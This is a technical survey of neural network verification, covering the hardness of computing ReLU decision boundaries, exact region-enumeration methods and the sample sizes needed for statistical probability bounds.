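Most of the theory concerns the number of linear regions, which limits the number of boundary pieces. Stargalla and colleagues study the counting problem under their six definitions of a region. Depending on the definition, the regions counted are activation patterns, full-dimensional patterns, the fewest convex pieces that suffice, connected open sets with one formula, connected closed sets with one formula, or sets of all inputs with one formula, connected or not. No count is larger than the one before it. For max(−y, min(0, −x)), the six counts are 8, 6, 4, 3, 3 and 3. For networks with one hidden layer, exact counting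 is #P-hard under all six definitions.

Their proof uses hyperplane arrangements. Each unit in a single hidden layer switches between active and inactive at a hyperplane, and together the hyperplanes cut the input space into cells. Nathan Linial proved in 1986 that counting the cells of an arrangement is #P-complete, using arrangements built from graphs. Each edge between nodes i and j gives the hyperplane x_i = x_j. A cell determines which end of each edge has the larger value, so it gives every edge an arrow pointing to that end. The arrows can't form a loop, because no number is larger than itself, and every loop-free choice of arrows occurs. A triangle has eight ways to place its three arrows, two of which are loops, so its arrangement has six cells, one for each order of three numbers.

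The same idea shows that boundary pieces are as hard to count as regions. Let the output be the sum of |x_i − x_j| over the edges, minus 1. Inside each cell, the sum is a linear function that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so it equals 1 on exactly one flat piece. The boundary therefore has as many pieces as the arrangement has cells. For the triangle, the boundary is a prism with six sides. It has 2^(n−1) pieces for a path through n nodes, and n! pieces if every pair of nodes is joined. For an arbitrary graph, counting the pieces means counting the graph's loop-free arrow placements, which is #P-complete.

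With more layers, even a crude question such as whether the network has more than one region becomes hard. This can be tested efficiently for a network with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, it is NP-complete under the last four definitions, the ones that depend only on the function the network computes. Stargalla and colleagues build a network that outputs zero everywhere except in small cubes around the satisfying assignments of a formula. If the formula has no satisfying assignments, the output is zero everywhere and the whole input space is one region.

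This also makes the number of regions hard to approximate. With a third hidden layer, the network can be built so that every satisfying assignment creates at least 2^n regions, where n is the number of inputs. The network then has either one region or at least 2^n + 1, so an estimate that is always within a smaller factor than that would settle satisfiability. With two hidden layers, the gap can be amplified by adding up k copies of a network, each with its own inputs. This raises the number of regions to the k-th power, so "one or at least two" becomes "one or at least 2^k".

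Neither argument covers the number of activation patterns, because a network that outputs zero everywhere can still have many patterns. The arguments also don't cover networks with one hidden layer. For those networks, the question is whether a fast algorithm can estimate the number of cells in a hyperplane arrangement to within a polynomial factor. As of May 2025, Stargalla and colleagues knew of no answer either way.

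### Networks with few inputs

All the hard examples with one hidden layer have many inputs, and the boundary is easier to compute when there are few. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, each unit divides the input plane along a line, and 100 lines make at most 5,051 regions. With five inputs the limit is about 79 million. With 100 inputs it is 2^100, because every combination of units being on or off can occur.

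According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026), any network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units has at most on the order of n^(hd) regions, and a straightforward algorithm can go through them in about that much time. If d and h are fixed, n^(hd) is a fixed power of the width n, so the exact boundary can be computed in polynomial time.

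A running time of n^(hd) can still be impractical. With five inputs (d) and six hidden layers (h) of 50 units each (n), it is 50^30, or about 10^51. A better algorithm would let the number of inputs affect only a constant factor, so that the time grows like 2^d times the square of the network's size, for example. Froese and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists under a standard assumption, even for one hidden layer and the simple question of whether the output is ever positive.

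The proof encodes the search for a clique, a set of graph nodes that are all joined to one another. The nodes come in k colours, and the clique must contain one of each. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour. Suppose there are three colours with two nodes each, numbered 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21. For each colour, one part of the network outputs a narrow spike of height 1 at each of that colour's two numbers and zero elsewhere, using three ReLUs per spike. For each pair of colours, another part outputs a spike wherever the two inputs add up to the sum of two joined nodes' numbers. If nodes 1 and 8 are joined, for example, there is a spike at 9. The numbers are chosen so that all the pairwise sums differ, so a sum of 9 can only mean that edge.

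If the graph contains a clique with all three colours, some input hits all six spikes and the output is 6. Otherwise the output never exceeds 5. Subtracting 5.5 from the output gives a network that has a decision boundary exactly when the clique exists. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that solving three-literal satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it holds, the exponent in the running time of any clique search must grow in proportion to k, the size of the clique. The exponent for finding the boundary must then grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so going through all the regions is close to the best possible general method.

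Depth has to be limited too, because Froese and colleagues show that with unlimited depth the problem is NP-hard even for a single real-valued input. The digits of one real number can encode many choices, and successive layers can extract them one at a time.

### Narrow networks

Verifying a deep network can be hard even when each layer has only a few units. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that verification on the interval from 0 to 1 is already NP-complete at width 4. With one unit per layer, verification takes polynomial time because the output has few linear pieces and can only rise or only fall as the input grows. The paper leaves widths 2 and 3 open.

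The construction encodes an entire assignment as one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. With two variables, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary digits would not work because a ReLU network is continuous, and the leading binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. In base 4, there is a gap between the numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3, so the network's output can change gradually across it.

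The network processes the digits once for each clause. It raises a flag at the start of the clause and lowers it if any literal in the clause is true. For the formula "(y1 or not y2) and (not y1 or y2)", the input 7/16 violates the second clause and leaves the flag at 3/4. The input 5/16, which stands for "true, true", satisfies both clauses and leaves the flag at 0.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, and the network must not accept them. A separate part with two units per layer therefore outputs zero at the 2^n valid codes and a positive number almost everywhere else. The number of unwanted zeros grows exponentially with n, but each lies so close to a shorter code that the network can correct it. The network's output is then 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 for every input if it is not. As before, subtracting 1/4 turns the question of satisfiability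 into whether a boundary exists.

This theorem depends on extreme precision. The zones around the valid codes have width 4 to the power −(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2). For a modest formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses, that is about 10^−1482. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds numbers smaller than about 10^−324 to zero, so nobody could run the network on standard hardware. The result rules out an algorithm that handles every narrow network in exact arithmetic, but it is weak evidence about narrow networks that people could train. The tent network with 40 units avoids this problem because ordinary 32-bit numbers represent all its boundary points exactly.

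Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) reach the same width by a different method in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. They build a block of width 4 that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, when its output is repeatedly fed back as its input. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the output ever enters a given box. But a network with a fixed number of layers has finitely many regions, so its boundary is always computable in principle.

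### Random noise on the weights

The need for such precision suggests that hard networks may rely on exact coincidences between weights, which would never occur in a network produced by noisy training. If so, the boundary of a trained network might be easier to compute. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed smoothed analysis, which can test this kind of possibility. An adversary picks the worst instance, random noise disturbs every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Smoothed analysis explained why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice even though it is slow on specially built problems.

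Soltanalian applies smoothed analysis to verification by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, then rounding the results to a fixed number of binary digits. The main theorem is that verification remains hard when the noise has a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. No verifier that is always correct can run in polynomial time, averaged over the noise, for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

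The reduction at the start of this section is too sensitive to noise to prove this. The maximum for a satisfiable formula exceeds the maximum for an unsatisfiable one by as little as 1/3, however many clauses there are. The effects of the noise add up over as many as 14 parameters per clause, so in a large network they could easily outweigh that gap. Soltanalian therefore starts from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. For a formula with m clauses, the maximum is then either m/3 or at most 0.3m. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. At the stated noise level, the errors shift the output by at most about 0.009m on average. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, so the margin remains larger than the average shift. The chance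 that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is under 0.04% because every formula in the proof has at least 64 clauses.

Numerical experiments in the same paper show how much the growing margin matters. They combine up to 128 copies of the eight-clause network and measure how much noise the proof's error bound can tolerate. As the number of copies grows from 1 to 128, the tolerable noise stays at about 0.0011 if every copy contains a violated clause, but falls from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 if only one does.

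The theorem covers only very weak noise. Most weights in the encoding are between 1/3 and 1 in size, so an error of 0.0005 changes them by roughly a tenth of a percent. In the experiments, with noise of 0.042 and 128 copies, the answer was still correct 99.1% of the time. Noise of 0.063 shifted the maximum systematically, and adding copies no longer brought the reliability close to 100%. At that level the network no longer encodes its formula dependably, so the proof doesn't apply, though the network may still be hard to verify. The theorem does show that hardness is not confined to isolated networks and survives very small changes to the weights.

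### What this leaves open about trained networks

Researchers designed each of these networks to contain a formula, a graph or a computer, rather than training it. The theorems rule out a fast method that works on all such designs, but there is no reason to expect gradient descent on a set of photographs to produce such a network. Soltanalian says that the result does not predict how long verification takes on trained networks, and lists conditions under which fast exact algorithms remain possible, including a limited number of unstable units and wide margins created by training.

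The number of unstable units probably explains much of the gap between theory and practice, because only these units can divide a box into regions, however large the rest of the network is. The aircraft collision networks in the verification competition are the same size as the example whose region bound was 10^51, yet the winning verifier settled all their properties. But about 5% of the runs in Kaulen's experiment timed out, even though those networks had been trained for provable robustness. Trained networks are clearly easier than the worst case, but no theorem guarantees that a particular one will be manageable.

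Evidence also suggests that training produces relatively few regions. Stargalla and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick for this, and suggest that it might allow faster counting algorithms for networks trained by gradient descent. They do not have such an algorithm, but their hardness results do not rule one out.

However, "few" is relative to an enormous maximum. A network with 300 hidden units has up to 2^300 activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. If training eliminated all but one in 10^60 of them, 2 × 10^30 would remain, more than the number of boundary points in the tent network with 200 units. A small region count makes the full boundary accessible only if the count is small in absolute terms, as it was for the two-input classifiers of Piwek and colleagues, whose boundaries had a few hundred pieces. The region count is also only an upper limit on the number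 of boundary pieces. If we subtract 2 instead of 1/2 from the output of the tent network with a million regions, it keeps those regions but has no boundary.

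## How do exact methods trace the boundary, and how large a network can they handle?

Most exact methods list linear regions, so their running time depends on how many regions a network has, not on the 2^N activation patterns that N hidden units allow. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Current programs can list every region in a bounded domain for some networks with up to about ten inputs. For image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs, exact methods have covered only lines, flat slices or single regions.

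### Cutting the domain layer by layer

The usual procedure starts from a bounded domain, such as a square or cube of inputs, and cuts it wherever a hidden unit switches. A unit in the first layer switches along a straight line (a plane if there are three inputs). A unit in a deeper layer switches along a bent line, because its own inputs come from units that switch. Within each cell left by the earlier layers, however, the line is straight. If those layers compute Ax + b on a cell, a unit with weights w and bias c switches where

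w·(Ax + b) + c = 0,

which is a single linear equation in x. The procedure cuts the cell along these lines, works out the new A and b for each part, and moves on to the next layer.

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) proves that one can treat the output f of a two-class network as one last unit. To find the decision boundary, one solves f = 0 in each final cell, keeps the part of the solution that lies inside the cell, and takes the union of these parts. With more classes, one instead solves for the points where two or more classes tie for the highest output.

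In the running example, on the square where x1 and x2 both run from −2 to 2, the line x1 = 0 cuts the square into two rectangles, and x2 = 0 cuts those into four smaller squares. On each of them f is affine, so its values at the corners determine it. In the upper right square, f is −1 at (0, 0), 1 at (2, 0), 1 at (0, 2) and 3 at (2, 2). Its sign changes halfway along the bottom and left sides, so the boundary piece runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The same calculation gives a piece from (1, 0) to (1, −2) in the lower right square and one from (0, 1) to (−2, 1) in the upper left. In the lower left square, f is −1 at all four corners, so there is no boundary piece.

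### Storing edges instead of regions

Cutting each cell separately repeats work. The point (1, 0) lies on the border between two cells, so a program that handles cells one at a time computes it twice. With D inputs, 2^(D−1) cells meet at a typical edge, so for a network with eight inputs the program would compute the same point 128 times. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) avoids this by storing only corners and edges.

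For each unit in turn, the method evaluates the network at every corner and compares the signs of the unit's weighted sum at the two ends of each edge. If the signs differ, the unit switches on that edge. The weighted sum is affine along the edge, so linear interpolation gives the exact switching point, which becomes a new corner. The method must then join the new corners across each cell without using a list of cells.

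Sign vectors make this possible by recording whether each unit's weighted sum is positive (+), negative (−) or zero (0). In the example, the edge from (0, 0) to (2, 0) has the sign vector (+, 0), because unit 1 is on and unit 2 is at its switching point. Replacing the zero with + and then with − gives (+, +) and (+, −), the cells on either side of the edge. The edge from (0, 0) to (0, 2) has the sign vector (0, +), which gives (+, +) and (−, +). The sign of f changes on both edges, and both belong to the cell (+, +), so the method joins their new corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to form the diagonal piece. The whole square has nine corners and twelve edges. The sign of f changes on four of the edges, and joining the new corners of those that share a cell gives the three pieces.

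On a consumer graphics card, Berzins's program handles millions of corners and edges in seconds. The tests used networks with four layers of 10 to 40 units and between one and ten inputs, and Berzins considers more than eight inputs impractical even for small networks. The limit is roughly explained by Hanin and Rolnick's result that the number of regions in a typical network with N hidden units and D inputs grows no faster than about N^D/D!. For 40 units, this is 800 with two inputs and about 160 million with eight. Berzins also cites an earlier count for a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and only 22 hidden units. It had millions of regions, and counting them took tens of hours on a server.

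Someone who wants only the boundary can discard most of the edges during the computation. If both ends of an edge have the same sign for every later unit, including the output, the boundary cannot cross that edge. Berzins tried this on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, trained to represent the outline of a rabbit, and the final number of edges fell from 2,576 to 228.

Analytical Marching, an older method for three-dimensional shapes, visits only the regions that the boundary passes through. It starts at a known boundary point and moves from one flat piece to the next by switching on or off the unit whose state changes at their shared edge. Its running time depends on the number of boundary pieces. It can reach only the pieces connected to its starting point, so it needs a starting point on each separate part of the boundary, and finding even one boundary point is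 NP-hard in general.

### Moving from region to region

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) list the regions themselves by crossing from neighbour to neighbour. They want to prove that controlled systems, such as a pendulum with a neural network controller, settle at a resting point. The proof requires a condition to hold in every region of a second ReLU network, so their program must list all of that network's regions.

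The program finds one region and works out which inequalities form its sides. Most do not, because most units do not switch anywhere near the region. It then crosses each side by reversing the corresponding inequality, and checks whether a region actually lies beyond by solving a small linear program for the largest ball that fits there. It records the activation patterns it has visited to avoid repeating them. The program does this one layer at a time, with each region of the first layer becoming a separate domain for the second layer, and so on. Many processor cores can therefore work on different domains without sharing a list.

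On a 64-core processor with no graphics card, Hyperlyve listed the regions of several networks from the verification competition and elsewhere.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 4 of 256, 2 of 16, 1 of 8 | 280,217 | 77.6 s |
| Stanford Bunny (a 3D shape) | 3 | 3 of 16 | 31,168 | 5.2 s |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 6 of 50 | 39,835 | 8.0 s |
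| LunarLander (game control) | 8 | 2 of 64 | 734 | 4.6 s |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 2 of 256 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 s |

The worst-case bound for a network the size of the ACAS Xu network was about 10^51 regions, but the program found fewer than 40,000 in the domain it searched. The region counts for the two networks with eight inputs differ by a factor of more than 8,000, so neither the number of inputs nor the number of layers predicts the count well.

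Of two competing programs, RPM took 350 seconds on ACAS Xu and Relucent took 1,212, and neither finished TaxiNet or Rejoin within an hour. On some of the smallest networks, one or the other was faster than Hyperlyve. Yarbrough and colleagues' program also returns the corners of every region. They were not looking for a class boundary, but it can be found from there just by evaluating the output at each corner.

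### Boundary pieces as edges of a convex hull

Piwek and colleagues count boundary pieces without cutting up a domain. They use tropical geometry, a branch of algebra in which the maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. Any ReLU network with one output can be written as P − Q, where P and Q are each the maximum of finitely many affine functions. Each layer preserves this form because ReLU(P − Q) = max(P, Q) − Q.

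The method represents each affine function a·x + b by the point (a, b). A function is the largest in its set on some region exactly when its point is a corner of the upper surface of the set's convex hull. A boundary piece is where a function from P and a function from Q tie for largest, and it corresponds to an edge of that surface joining a P point to a Q point.

For the running example, P = max(0, x1, x2, x1 + x2) and Q = 1. The points of P are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and Q is the single point (0, 0, 1). The first point of P lies directly below Q, so it is not on the upper surface. The surface over the other four points has five edges. Three of them join Q to a point of P:

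- The edge to (1, 0, 0) is the piece where x1 = 1.
- The edge to (0, 1, 0) is the piece where x2 = 1.
- The edge to (1, 1, 0) is the piece where x1 + x2 = 1.

The last two edges join points of P to each other and correspond to borders between regions inside the positive class.

This count covers the whole plane instead of a chosen square. Earlier tropical methods computed a set that contains the boundary along with other surfaces, so they gave only upper bounds on the number of pieces. But adding two maxima requires a point for every pair of functions, one from each maximum, so the sets of points can grow very quickly from layer to layer.

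This method produced the counts of 491 boundary pieces after ordinary training and 254 after adversarial training. Adding random noise to the training inputs also reduced the number of boundary pieces. During training, this number changed largely independently of the total number of affine pieces and the size of the weights, so counting all the affine pieces is a poor substitute for counting those on the boundary. Piwek and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary count ignores how long each piece is and how the pieces fit together.

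### Restricting the network to a line

A full list is impractical for a network with thousands of inputs, but the same cutting procedure takes little computation on a line. ExactLine, the version in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019), takes two input points, Q and R, and divides the segment between them into parts on which the network is affine.

If a first-layer unit's weighted sum is q at Q and r at R, with opposite signs, the unit switches on or off at a fraction q/(q − r) of the way from Q to R. The method sorts these fractions to divide the segment into parts, then repeats the calculation for the next layer within each part.

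Consider the segment from (−1, 1.5) to (2, −1.5) in the running example. Unit 1 goes from −1 to 2 and switches a third of the way along, at (0, 0.5). Unit 2 goes from 1.5 to −1.5 and switches halfway, at (0.5, 0). The value of f is 0.5 at the start of the segment, −0.5 at both switching points and 1 at the end. Interpolating between these values puts the boundary at (−0.5, 1) and (1, −0.5). Someone who evaluated only the two ends would find the positive class at both and could miss the negative stretch between them. Even the exact result doesn't reveal the diagonal piece of the boundary, because x1 + x2 equals 0.5 on the whole segment and so the segment never crosses that piece.

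Each layer of d units cuts each existing part into at most d + 1 smaller ones, so l layers produce at most (d + 1)^l parts. For a fixed number of layers, this limit grows as a fixed power of the width. With six layers of 50 units, it is about 18 billion, far below 10^51 but still too many to list easily. The actual number of parts can also be large in a deep network. The tent network with 20 layers of two units has about a million parts between 0 and 1, against a limit of 3.5 billion.

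Trained networks stay well below these limits because most units never change state along a given segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur processed networks with over 60,000 units in seconds. For three networks that classify small photographs, the line from a black image to a test image had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 parts. Very large image classifiers took over an hour, mainly because of max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. Networks trained to resist tampering had up to five times fewer parts for the same change in the input. Piwek and colleagues similarly found a lower boundary count after adversarial training.

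Sotoudeh and Thakur also applied the method to an ACAS Xu network, which advises an aircraft on how to turn. They varied the distance to an aircraft approaching head-on. The exact method found a stretch of "strong left" on a line where the advice was otherwise "weak left", which a plot of sampled points missed. By combining many such lines, they found a region behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could cause a weak turn towards the intruder. Denser sampling would probably have revealed both, but the sampled plot did not show how dense the samples needed to be.

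### Restricting the network to a slice

SplineCam does the same for a flat two-dimensional slice. The network's first weighted sums are affine functions of the slice's two coordinates, s and t, so on the slice a classifier with thousands of inputs is an ordinary network with two inputs. SplineCam draws the lines where the first layer's neurons switch on or off, finds where the lines cross, and identifies the cells by tracing the shortest closed loops of edges. It then repeats the process inside each cell for the next layer.

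A thousand lines can divide a plane into at most 500,501 regions. For an untrained layer of 1,000 units with 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found 132,569 in the square it examined, because not all of the lines cross inside it. This took 134 seconds on a machine with eight graphics cards. The number of inputs hardly mattered, but the kind of layer did. On one slice of handwritten-digit inputs, a fully connected network had 318 regions, while a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, had 8,814 despite having fewer parameters.

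Humayun and colleagues also traced the boundary of a convolutional network that distinguishes tabby cats from Egyptian cats. They used three slices, each through three photographs, and the program found about 60,000 to 120,000 regions per slice in five to fourteen minutes. The slices with more regions had more sharply curved boundaries. This seems to conflict with Piwek and colleagues' finding that boundary and region counts vary independently. However, three slices are weak evidence, and Piwek and colleagues followed the counts during training rather than comparing places in one network.

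The much larger image classifier VGG16 took about seven minutes for around a thousand regions. Humayun and colleagues had replaced the standard network's max-pooling layers with simpler operations.

### Cutting only where it is needed

One can also postpone the cuts instead of restricting the inputs. Duan and colleagues store the network as an unexpanded formula and keep a lower and an upper bound on its output in every cell. Their method cuts a cell only when it visits that cell and the bounds there don't determine whether a unit is on. Each cut adds at most one cell, so B cuts leave at most B + 1 cells.

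In the running example, suppose x1 runs from 0.5 to 2 and x2 from −2 to −0.5. The bounds show that unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off throughout this region, so the method obtains f = x1 − 1 and the boundary piece without any cuts. The square from −0.5 to 0.4 needs no cuts either, because simple bounds prove that f is negative there.

In a cell where the formula has reduced to a single affine function, the two bounds meet and the result is exact. It stays exact when the method later splits other cells. If the method uses up its allotted splits, its bounds are still valid and it can return "unknown", as in branch and bound. Tracing the whole boundary would still require refining every cell that the boundary crosses.

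Duan and colleagues computed the affine formula around each of 9,760 correctly classified test images for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. These formulas describe thousands of separate regions exactly, but they do not show how the boundary continues between those regions, and the researchers did not try to trace it.

The table compares the largest or most informative result for each method.

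| Method | Inputs | Network | Result | Where it is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExactLine | thousands | over 60,000 units | seconds | one line segment |
| SplineCam | 8,002 | one layer of 1,000 units | 132,569 regions in 134 s | a square on one slice |
| SplineCam | thousands | VGG16, 138 million parameters | about 1,000 regions in 7 minutes | a small part of one slice |
| Edge subdivision | up to 10 | four layers of 10 to 40 units | millions of corners and edges in seconds | a bounded domain |
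| Tropical counting | 2 | small classifiers | 491 and 254 boundary pieces | the whole plane |
| Just-in-time refinement | 784 | layers of 128 and 64 units | 9,760 local formulas | the region around each image |
| Hyperlyve | 8 | two layers of 256 units | 6.37 million regions in 16 minutes | a bounded domain |

### Why a slice does not locate the boundary elsewhere

An exact slice puts no limit on what the network does outside it. To see this, add a third input to the running example and define

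F(x1, x2, x3) = f(x1, x2) + 1000 ReLU(x3) + 1000 ReLU(−x3).

On the slice x3 = 0, F and f are identical, so SplineCam would draw the same three pieces. The nearest boundary point to (0.25, 0.25, 0) on that slice is 0.354 away. But at (0.25, 0.25, 0.0005) the two new hidden units add 0.5 to the output, and F is zero. The true robustness radius is therefore less than 0.0005, so adding two hidden units was enough to make the distance measured on the slice more than 700 times the true radius.

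A two-dimensional slice can miss nearby parts of the boundary even when the network wasn't specially built. The 64 × 64 colour images that Humayun and colleagues used have 12,288 inputs. If the nearest part of the boundary is flat and at distance r from an image, a randomly oriented slice through the image typically meets it at about 78r, assuming the flat part extends that far. This is because the slice's two directions capture only about √(2/12,288), or 1/78, of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A slice through three photographs isn't random, but it contains only weighted combinations of them, so it generally misses the patterns that deliberate tampering adds.

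A slice gives an upper limit on the robustness radius, since any boundary point on it is also on the full boundary, but it can't give a lower limit. When Humayun and colleagues followed the cat classifier through training, the boundary left one of the displayed squares between epochs 100 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). That picture alone doesn't show how far the boundary had moved from the photographs in other directions.

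Humayun and colleagues suggest that one slice may be enough to characterise the regions around an image. They took 20 randomly oriented slices through each of five images, and the average region size varied about ten times less between slices than individual region sizes varied within a slice. This is reasonable evidence that a slice can estimate how finely a network divides the space near an image, but it isn't evidence of where the boundary lies, because the boundary's position can differ greatly between slices with the same average region size.

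### What rounding does to "exact"

Like verifiers, these algorithms are exact only in exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding has two kinds of effect on the boundary they compute.

Rounding can move the computed boundary slightly. If it changes f by 10^−7 near a piece where the gradient has length 0.001, the computed piece moves by 10^−4. Sotoudeh and Thakur found such errors small and unlikely to matter in practice. SplineCam uses 64-bit numbers because it has to solve many linear equations, so its results describe a 64-bit version of a network that may normally run at lower precision. Berzins checked that units that should be exactly zero at a computed corner were close to zero. In a network with four layers of ten units, the largest error was about a ten-millionth of the domain's width. Berzins notes that this error in the units' values is related to the error in the corner's position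 but is not the same. The local formulas of Duan and colleagues also differed from the digit classifier's own output, by about 10^−6 on average.

Rounding can also make the program add or miss a small piece, because a weighted sum that is almost zero at a corner can get the wrong sign. Edge subdivision assumes that no unit is exactly zero at a corner formed by earlier units. This holds for almost all networks but fails for those without biases, because the surface where each first-layer unit switches then passes through the origin. Yarbrough and colleagues report that RPM gave incorrect results on networks with many such surfaces.

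Hyperlyve allows for surfaces that meet in this way, but it ignores any region where the largest ball that fits inside is smaller than a set tolerance. Any piece of the boundary inside such a sliver would be missing from the list. A program that starts from a single input and moves only between neighbouring regions could miss more, because it could not cross the sliver to reach the regions beyond it.

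Programming errors are a separate risk. Duan and colleagues give the correct inequality for the side where a unit is off, and tell readers to change a sign if their copy of the code has it wrong. The wrong sign would make the program cut cells in the wrong place, however precise its arithmetic.

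## How many random samples does a tight probability bound need?

Sampling doesn't enumerate linear regions, so it avoids the growth in their number that stops exact methods. It can bound the violation probability p, which is the chance that a random input breaks the property. The number of independent samples needed depends on how precise the bound must be and how rare violations are. A larger network makes each sample slower to evaluate but doesn't increase the number needed.

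### A fixed margin of error

Suppose k of n samples break the property. The natural estimate of p is the share k/n, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share is wrong by η or more:

P(|k/n − p| ≥ η) ≤ 2e^(−2nη²).

The proof uses the average of e^(t(k − np)), where t > 0. This average is a product of n factors, one per sample, because the samples are independent. Each factor is at most e^(t²/8), because a sample adds either 0 or 1 to the count. If the share is too high by η or more, then k − np is at least nη. Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a positive quantity exceeds a large multiple of its average, shows that the probability of such an error is at most e^(nt²/8 − tnη). Choosing t = 4η makes this bound e^(−2nη²). The same bound holds for shares that are too low, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

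To keep the chance of failure below δ, we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, n is 2.65 million. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% less than doubles n, but a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many samples.

The number of inputs to the network does not appear in the formula. Each evaluation, whether of two coordinates or 150,528 pixel values, ends in a yes or a no, and the count of yeses has the same binomial distribution in both cases. Cutting the input space into boxes takes exponentially more work as inputs are added, but estimating a probability does not. (The distance to the boundary is a different quantity, and the number of inputs does affect how much a probability tells us about it.)

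### Few violations or none

If p were p0 or more, n samples would all miss the violations with probability at most (1 − p0)^n. A run with no violations therefore shows that p is below p0 with confidence 1 − δ once this probability falls to δ, which takes about

n = ln(1/δ) / p0

samples. At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so certifying that p is below one in a million takes 3 million samples.

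The same formula gives the number of samples needed to find a violation. In the running example, the triangle that breaks f < 0 on the square from −0.5 to 0.51 has probability 1.96 × 10^−4, so about 15,300 samples give a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. A classifier with thousands of inputs and the same violation probability would need the same number.

The 3 million samples certify p < 10^−6 only if none of them is a violation. If the true p is half of 10^−6, that happens 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of seeing no violations, p must be about 28 times smaller than 10^−6. We can allow for one violation if we plan for it in advance, but this raises the required number of samples to 4.7 million. If we instead keep sampling until the bound looks good enough, the stated confidence no longer holds.

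The exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, works for any number of violations. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) define it in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. For a failure chance α and k observed violations, the upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would have probability α/2, and the lower end is the value at which k or more would. If 17 of 1,000 samples are violations, the 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 2.7%. Hoeffding's inequality gives the wider interval of 0% to 6.0% because it allows for the largest possible spread, which occurs at p = 0.5.

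The choice of formula matters most when violations are very rare. Suppose the probability p of a violation is one in a million and we want to estimate it to within 10% with 95% confidence. The number of violations in n samples has mean np and standard deviation about √(np), so we need 1.96√(np) to be at most a tenth of np. That takes 384 expected violations, or 384 million samples. Hoeffding's formula with the same margin, η = 10^−7, gives 184 trillion.

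| Goal | Confidence | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate p to within 0.01 | 99% | 26,500 |
| Estimate p to within 0.001 | 99% | 2.65 million |
| Show p < 0.001, with no violation seen | 95% | 3,000 |
| Show p < 10^−6, with no violation seen | 95% | 3 million |
| Estimate p = 10^−6 to within 10% | 95% | 384 million |

With no violations in the sample, the lower end of the interval is always zero. To get a positive lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, Nazeri and colleagues used a program that searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total cannot exceed the true probability, even if the search misses most harmful answers. For one harmful request to a small Llama model, the search gave a lower bound of 4 × 10^−7 with a limit of 1,000 generated tokens (words and word fragments). The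 exact binomial interval with the same limit ran from 0 to 0.052, so its upper end was still about 120,000 times the lower bound from the search.

### Testing against a threshold

Users often need to know only whether p is below some limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for this question called PROVERO. It should return "yes" if p is at most θ and "no" if p is above θ + η, each with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is between those two values, either answer is acceptable.

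The obvious method is to estimate p to within η/2. Baluta and colleagues calculate how many samples this takes using a Chernoff bound, which is like Hoeffding's inequality except that its exponent also depends on p. If p could be anything up to 1, their version requires 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is 55 million samples, which would take over 1,083 hours on a graphics processor at 70.9 milliseconds per evaluation.

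Hoeffding's inequality is sharper here and requires 2 ln(1/δ)/η² samples, which is 9.2 million and would take about 181 hours. No inequality can remove the 1/η² factor, because it comes from the randomness of the sample. The observed share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.001 at p = 0.1 and n = 90,000, so a sample of that size cannot reliably distinguish 0.1 from 0.101. Distinguishing two shares half as far apart requires halving the standard deviation, which takes four times as many samples.

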